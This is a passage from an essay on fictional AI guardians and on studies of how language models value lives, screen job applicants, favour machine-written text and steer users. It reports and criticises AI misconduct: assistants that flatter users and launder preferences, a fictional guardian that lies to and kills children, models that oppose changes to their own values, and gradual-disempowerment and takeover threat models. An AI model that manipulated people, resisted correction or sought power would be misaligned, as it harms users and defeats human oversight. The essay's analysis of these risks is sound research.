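where *v* is how fast the world changes, *w* how fast people learn from it, λ how fast the assistant updates its picture and α how hard it pulls. With the paper's usual settings (α and λ both 0.1, *w* 0.05) the lag is 40*v*, twice what it would be without the pull. If α rises to 0.5, the lag is 120*v*.

The distance between the person and the assistant, however, is *v*/λ, or 10*v*, no matter how hard the assistant pulls. People in the model decide how much to use the assistant by how well it seems to agree with them, so they keep using it just as much while it holds them further and further back. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". An assistant that flatters people hides the remaining disagreement, which makes the trap harder to escape. The people are simulated and follow rules that the researchers wrote, so the figures don't show how large the effect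 is in real life. The model does show that agreement between a person and a machine is different from either of them being right.

The proposed remedy is to weaken the pull whenever a person's values no longer suit her circumstances, and to update the assistant's picture faster. This might work for a personal assistant that does not control the person's world, but a guardian could change the circumstances to suit the values it had taught.

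Other proposals look for a check outside the relationship between person and machine. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) advises people to put the same question to several AI systems and compare the answers. People under a single guardian have no second system to ask. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system instils its own aims in people and then serves those aims as if they were theirs. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that people must be able to challenge important decisions through recognised procedures, and that no gain in efficiency can outweigh this requirement.

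According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), the safeguards should become stricter as a system's power over people's preferences grows. It lists endorsement on reflection, ways to contest decisions, disclosure, reversibility and independent measures of well-being. A machine guardian would therefore face the strictest requirements. Sledge's operation fails at least disclosure and reversibility. The guardian in the bunker might meet the disclosure requirement if it told the girl at sixteen everything it had done and why, but nobody can give her a different childhood. Independent measures would help her more. The researchers in Bucharest, for example, could judge the institutions without relying on the children's approval.

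*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, proposes that AI systems pursue good outcomes and the values people hope to live up to, rather than people's approval. This version of privileged reward works best when the aspirations come from somewhere other than the machine. In *I Am Mother*, Mother could sincerely say that it serves Daughter's highest ideals, but it taught her those ideals.

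### What approval and complaint are worth

Approval is evidence that a guardian treats people well only if they would be less likely to approve after bad treatment. Suppose a guardian is so good at shaping people that 99 in 100 approve if it treats them well and 98 in 100 approve if it treats them badly. If someone thought good and bad treatment equally likely, hearing one person approve should raise the estimated chance of good treatment only from 50 to about 50.3 per cent. Complaints are twice as common after bad treatment, so hearing one complaint should raise the estimated chance of bad treatment from 50 to about 67 per cent.

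This is a reason to listen more closely to the few who object than to the many who are content. The humanoids do the reverse and treat objection as an illness. The argument has limits, because some people complain about good treatment, and a guardian could also teach people what to complain about. But it explains why approval is better evidence about ordinary parents than about a guardian. Parents have less influence, so their children's judgments depend more on how the parents behaved, and a loving child's approval is some evidence that they behaved well.

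Williamson was able to judge the people who raised him. He later traced the emotional force of "With Folded Hands" to his first three years, on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother was so terrified of the surroundings that she kept him in a crib for too long. He remembered feeling overprotected by "people whom I couldn't hate because I loved them". His affection did not stop him from criticising them, but by then he had grown up, left and known other ways of living.

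Daughter in *I Am Mother* has spent about a day away from Mother. Her doubts came from evidence that Mother did not want her to find, and she acted on them despite sixteen years of training, so they deserve more weight than her praise would. Her decision to stay and raise the embryos is weaker evidence in Mother's favour, since all her lessons had prepared her for it. That does not make the decision wrong, because her brother needs somebody to look after him, and this is a good reason to stay no matter who taught her to care about it.

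## How today's AI systems judge and steer people

No machine guardian exists, so nobody can check directly whether its idea of a good human being would differ from ours. But *language models*, the AI systems behind chatbots, already do small parts of its job. Employers use them to screen job applicants, and people ask them how to live. Researchers have tested how these models choose between people and how far they try to influence them, and some results have changed a good deal between generations.

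### Trading one life against another

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, since models often favour an option because of its position.

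From the answers they estimated a *utility* for each event, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. They treated each utility as a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², so that the chance of the model choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is again the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is one half, the model picks x about 84 per cent of the time. The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The largest models also rarely went round in circles, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, which happened in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples sampled. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have acquired values in a meaningful sense, including some that their developers never intended.

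They then tested how the models value lives. For each country they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utility of saving N of its people, and compared the curves to see how many lives from one country the model would exchange for one from another. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, exchanged about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. It also put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

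The formula can produce a ratio of ten from a mild preference, even though such a ratio sounds like contempt for Americans. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the ratio is exp(d/a), where d is the gap between their values of b. If d is 0.46 and a is 1, the ratio is only 1.6. With the same d and a slope of 0.2, the ratio is 10, because such a flat curve rises by only 0.46 between saving one person and saving ten. A model whose preferences barely depend on the number of people saved will therefore seem to value some lives far less than others.

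The wording of the question also affects the results. The original question did not say that the people in the rejected option would die. When a critic reran the released code with that stated, the number of American lives GPT-4o treated as equal to one Japanese life fell from about 6 to 1.7. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gave GPT-4o a scale with a neutral midpoint, and the model chose the midpoint in every comparison among 11 countries. A scale without a midpoint again produced an unequal ranking. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models gave neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time when they had the option. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) used trade-offs specific to AI systems and found that coherent preferences were rare.

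The neutral answers do not settle what GPT-4o values either. A model may answer that all lives are equal because it was trained to, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o might deny any preference if asked outright. A guardian with two embryos and one free artificial womb has to bring one of them to birth first, so the forced question is in one way more relevant to it. But the guardian could draw lots, which the forced-choice test did not allow.

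An informal rerun on models from 2025 found that most still valued some groups far below others. GPT-5 valued white lives at about a twentieth of other lives, while Grok 4 Fast valued lives nearly equally. The rerun also gave a reason to distrust such ratios. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other immigration category and "illegal aliens" next to last, although the two phrases describe the same people. The model seems to have responded to the label's tone at least as much as to the people it named.

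It is also unclear whether these rankings affect anything a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the forced-choice test on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and again found coherent rankings, which correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If a model won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome it had ranked high, such as saving people of a nationality it favoured, or one it had ranked low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

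The work done for a preferred outcome won 51 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to try hard, their work won 77 per cent of the time, so the judges could recognise extra effort. The models also did worse work when the prize would fund something plainly harmful. Their rankings of nationalities and religions are therefore poor evidence that they would work harder for the people they rank highly.

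A guardian's favouritism would show more in its decisions than in its effort, however, and a forced choice tests decisions. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) describes earlier benchmark work in which models had to allocate medical care and assessed otherwise identical cases differently according to the patient's nationality, religion or body type.

Reasoning before answering seems to help, and reportedly brings the exchange rates between lives much closer to one. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) put 100 moral problems to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning switched on and off. Ten of the problems came in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's race, age or occupation. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict between versions in three of these ten problems without reasoning and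 in one with reasoning. Reasoning reduced the inconsistency in three of the five models and increased it in none. Ten problems is a very small sample, however, and consistent verdicts may still be wrong.

The hundred problems included a transplant case like the one in Daughter's lesson in *I Am Mother*. All five models agreed on 79 problems. On the other 21, their agreement was close to chance, and Madur observes that philosophers also dispute most of these cases. On this evidence, recent models do not share a morality alien to humans, though they might agree with one another on questions nobody has thought to ask.

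### Who gets the interview

Hiring is the clearest case in which AI systems already select people. Most of the largest American companies use Workday's screening software. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan audited 14 models with a method that economists use on human employers. They took about 6,000 real job advertisements and invented pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. Each model decided whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. In a field experiment with 108 large companies, human employers had favoured White names by 1.6 points.

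None of the models from 2024 or later favoured White names to a statistically significant degree. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, but most later models favoured women, including Claude 3 Haiku, by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap in either test. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias in the data and then moved the models towards neutrality. They regard both biases as unfair.

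Gaps of this size would matter more in a guardian's decisions than in a single employer's, because they would create selection pressure. Suppose a guardian let 51.5 per cent of one group and 48.5 per cent of another have children, a gap of 3 points. If the groups started equal in size and children belonged to their parents' group, the first would make up about 65 per cent of the population after ten generations.

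The audit suggests that developers can correct a bias they know about. Bias based on names is easy to test for by swapping the names, as economists have done for more than twenty years. But a preference for a certain temperament or way of speaking would be harder to detect, and fewer people would be looking for it.

### A taste for machine prose

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), later published in *PNAS*, Laurito and colleagues found that models tend to favour text written by models. They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models from 2023 and 2024 write their own version of each. The same five models then chose between the human and machine versions of every item, with the pair shown in both orders.

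Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, whereas human judges chose them only 36 per cent of the time. Model and human judges differed by 26 to 59 percentage points on product texts, a much larger and more consistent difference than any in the hiring audit. This shows that the models and the people judged the descriptions by different criteria, but not that the machine descriptions were worse.

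In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data to test whether each model was simply recognising its own work. A model that favours its own prose should choose its own texts more often than expected from how attractive those texts are to all the models and how much that model favours machine text in general. This extra preference was about 2 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data would almost certainly have revealed an effect of 5 points. Some models also strongly tended to choose by position, and in one run GPT-3.5 took the second text nine times in ten. This made individual results unreliable, but Żatuchin found no sign that it had hidden a preference for a model's own texts.

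In hiring, the models' shared taste becomes a bias against people who write their own résumés. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang had seven models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. The models consistently preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The models were less consistent in preferring their own versions to those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 did, but GPT-4o did so only some of the time, which broadly fits a shared taste. Telling a model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias against human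 writers by 17 to 63 per cent.

These experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may have different preferences. But the result suggests a problem with any exam that a guardian sets for children it has taught. Daughter learned to talk and reason from Mother, so her answers probably sound like Mother's. An examiner that prefers language like its own would score her higher for that, and would favour children who resembled it without intending to.

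In a 2024 experiment that Żatuchin also reanalysed, models answered questions from two passages, one found by a search and one written by a model. They leaned about 15 points further towards passages they had written themselves. A model's own passage repeats the answers the model would already give, so its preference for its own text was hard to separate from a preference for agreement. An AI examining children would have the same difficulty, since a child who agreed with it would also seem to reason well.

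### Respecting a choice

Besides choosing between people, a guardian would have to decide when to overrule them. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) treats it as unjustified paternalism when a system interferes with someone acting on well-informed and considered values. It adds that such interference often works by coercion or deception, and that people may go along with it because they depend on whoever is interfering. Daughter's first sixteen years fit this description, except that she had little chance to become well informed.

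Some people let today's AI assistants make decisions for them, though the assistants cannot force anyone to obey. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, describes conversations in which an assistant judged somebody's spending, dating, career or use of drugs and alcohol, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges. It told people what they "should" and "must" do without asking what mattered to them. They asked it whether they were doing the right thing, accepted its verdict and adopted its language. These cases show that a machine can gain this kind of authority because people ask it to take charge, but they do not show how common this is.

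An assistant that always deferred would cause a different problem. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) tests whether a user's instruction can make twelve models from six developers give up their preferred action. It calls a model *compliant* if it follows the instruction and *aligned* if it behaves as its developer intended. The two conflict when a developer wants the model to refuse an instruction. A fully compliant guardian would serve anyone who gave it orders, including someone like Wei, the secret ruler in *This Perfect Day*, but nobody could stop a guardian that never complied.

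In Mazeika and colleagues' forced choices, larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, though they moderately favoured power without coercion. They were also more opposed to future changes in their own values. This combination resembles Asimov's Machines, which hurt nobody and quietly sideline anyone who might change them. However, the evidence comes from the same kind of question that made GPT-4o seem to place a low value on American lives, and the researchers say it does not show models actively resisting correction.

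Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as immediate wishes, and also warns against paternalism. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on restraint, and said that the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. An AI guardian that followed Anthropic's rules would have more reason to look after people who had not asked for help than one that followed OpenAI's, and would rely on the warning against paternalism to hold it back.

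Companies can also rewrite such rules whenever they like. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of bias in how models handle requests that would shift power, cites a version of the Model Spec from 18 August 2026. Users can complain about a revision or switch to another company's assistant, but people under a guardian could only complain.

*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from written principles, includes a fuller rule against paternalism. The model should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of determining what is good for them", explain risks they may have missed, and then respect their choice, as long as this does not mean helping with seriously harmful conduct. The stated reason is that users have to live with the consequences. The rule is sensible for an assistant, but it assumes the user is an adult. A guardian cannot explain the risks of an airlock to a three-year-old and leave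 the decision to her, and the rule does not specify when she is old enough to decide.

### Preferences, roles or flourishing

Alignment researchers also disagree about what a machine should aim at when it acts. In a 2020 essay, Iason Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets: a person's instructions, what she meant by them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were informed and rational, what is objectively good for her, and moral values. He thinks the best target is a set of principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection.

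Mazeika and colleagues built a simulated citizens' assembly from census profiles and altered a model's utilities to match those of the assembly's members. The model's political bias fell, including on questions outside its training. Census data can make such an assembly representative, but its members are simulated, so real people cannot express their views through it.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject human preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean when they call something fair or cruel, and that a single scale of utility assumes people can always weigh one value against another. They propose that an AI system should follow the norms of its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help agree on those norms. Doctors are likewise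 expected to follow the standards of good medical practice rather than do whatever patients want or whatever would make them happiest.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to avoid harm and also help people flourish. They compare current safety work to a psychology that treats illness but has no account of a good life. In the research they draw on, flourishing includes health, satisfaction with life, a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships. They recognise that such a system could become paternalistic, particularly if it maximises well-being as a single quantity or hides the values it promotes. To prevent this, they want users and communities to choose its goals, and many independent bodies to oversee it. They distinguish guidance that people have consented to from goals that experts impose.

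Each target would define success differently for a guardian.

| Target | The guardian succeeds if | What a guardian makes difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | People get what they ask for or choose | It can influence what they ask for |
| Informed preferences | People get what they would want if they knew the facts and reasoned well | It has to predict this, and nobody else can check the prediction |
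| The norms of a role | It does the job in the way that everyone affected has agreed | People have never agreed that such a job should exist |
| Flourishing | People are healthy and have purpose, good character and close relationships, as they understand these things | Their understanding comes from the upbringing it gave them |

Mother would score fairly well on flourishing. Daughter is healthy, has a strong sense of purpose and is kind to strangers, though her only close relationship until the baby arrives is with a machine that lies to her. If Mother counted the flourishing of the whole future population, even killing the second child might seem reasonable. Laukkonen and colleagues probably do not intend this, since they want people to direct their own lives.

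The role-based view condemns the killing without measuring anything, because no teacher or foster parent may kill a child for failing an exam. It also creates a difficulty for defenders of guardians, because the nearest existing roles, parent and legal guardian, are temporary and answer to the courts. If these limits belong to the role, a permanent guardian that nobody could remove would violate the role's norms from the start. A defender could say that humanity's situation calls for a new role, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would then want the people affected to help write its rules, and those people might refuse.

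Relying on people's preferences leaves decisions to the people concerned, and using their informed preferences seems to correct the main faults of this approach. But *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that an AI which pushed people towards what it predicted they would want on reflection might be manipulating them in a more insidious way. The paper describes a test that would leave the final judgment to the person, in which a model recommends one of three articles and the reader reads all three before judging how well it understood her. This works for articles, but not for choices such as how a child is raised, because nobody can live through several childhoods and compare them.

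### Many systems and no ruler

Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose control of their future even if no single agent, such as a guardian, planned it. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they could not work without them. Companies needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures needed people to pass on ideas. If AI systems took over these roles, the institutions would have less reason to respond to what people wanted. Losing influence over one institution would also weaken people's influence over others, since people who no longer earn much have less say in politics, and a government that can raise its revenue from AI companies has less need of their consent.

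Kulveit and colleagues think this could follow from present trends and incentives, without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough, as firms and governments that rely on people lose ground to those that do not. Their reasoning resembles Bostrom's account of competition, but it starts from the software that people are now buying.

Such systems could also shape what kinds of people there are. Suppose parents choose an embryo by a score that predicts success at school, an AI tutor teaches the child to write, and an AI system later screens her job applications. If the screening software gives higher scores to the tutor's style of prose, families will want that tutor, and if it rewards whatever the embryo score predicts, they will want the score too. Together the systems would then favor a particular type of person, even though no company involved wants to breed or train one and nobody wrote the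 combined criterion.

Having many AI systems does not help much if they judge alike. Suppose an applicant has a 30 per cent chance of passing each of ten employers' screens. If the employers judge independently, she has a 97 per cent chance of passing at least one. If they all use software that gives the same result, her chance is still 30 per cent. Żatuchin's result suggests that models from different companies preferred similar prose. Mazeika's team found that larger models also had more similar utilities, and suspected that overlapping training data was the cause. The many independent overseers that Laukkonen's group wants would therefore need to differ in their judgments as well as in their owners. According to the paper on triage, adding a second AI system to audit the first may likewise create a false sense of safety if the auditor is not really independent.

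*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and others who write about gradual loss of control, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while human influence declines. This assumption is weak because people who are losing jobs and influence do not usually wait quietly for the process to finish. They may strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to buy things, and any of these could slow the technology. A defender of their argument can answer that such resistance works best while institutions still need people, so if the decline is slow, people might have too little power left to resist by the time most of them notice it.

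Another reply is that if each person had an AI system that truly served her, these systems could warn people of what was happening and help them act together. This would remove much of the danger, but it depends on what "served" means. A system that gave its user whatever she currently wanted would not protect her if other systems had already shaped her wants. One that aimed at her informed preferences or her flourishing might warn her, but it would also have more room to steer her.

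The Workday case gives some support to the critics. The applicants learned that software might be rejecting them, and a court agreed to hear their claims under laws written for human employers. They could bring those claims because there was a company to sue and a law against the discrimination they alleged, but no similar law protects people whose writing does not sound like a machine's.
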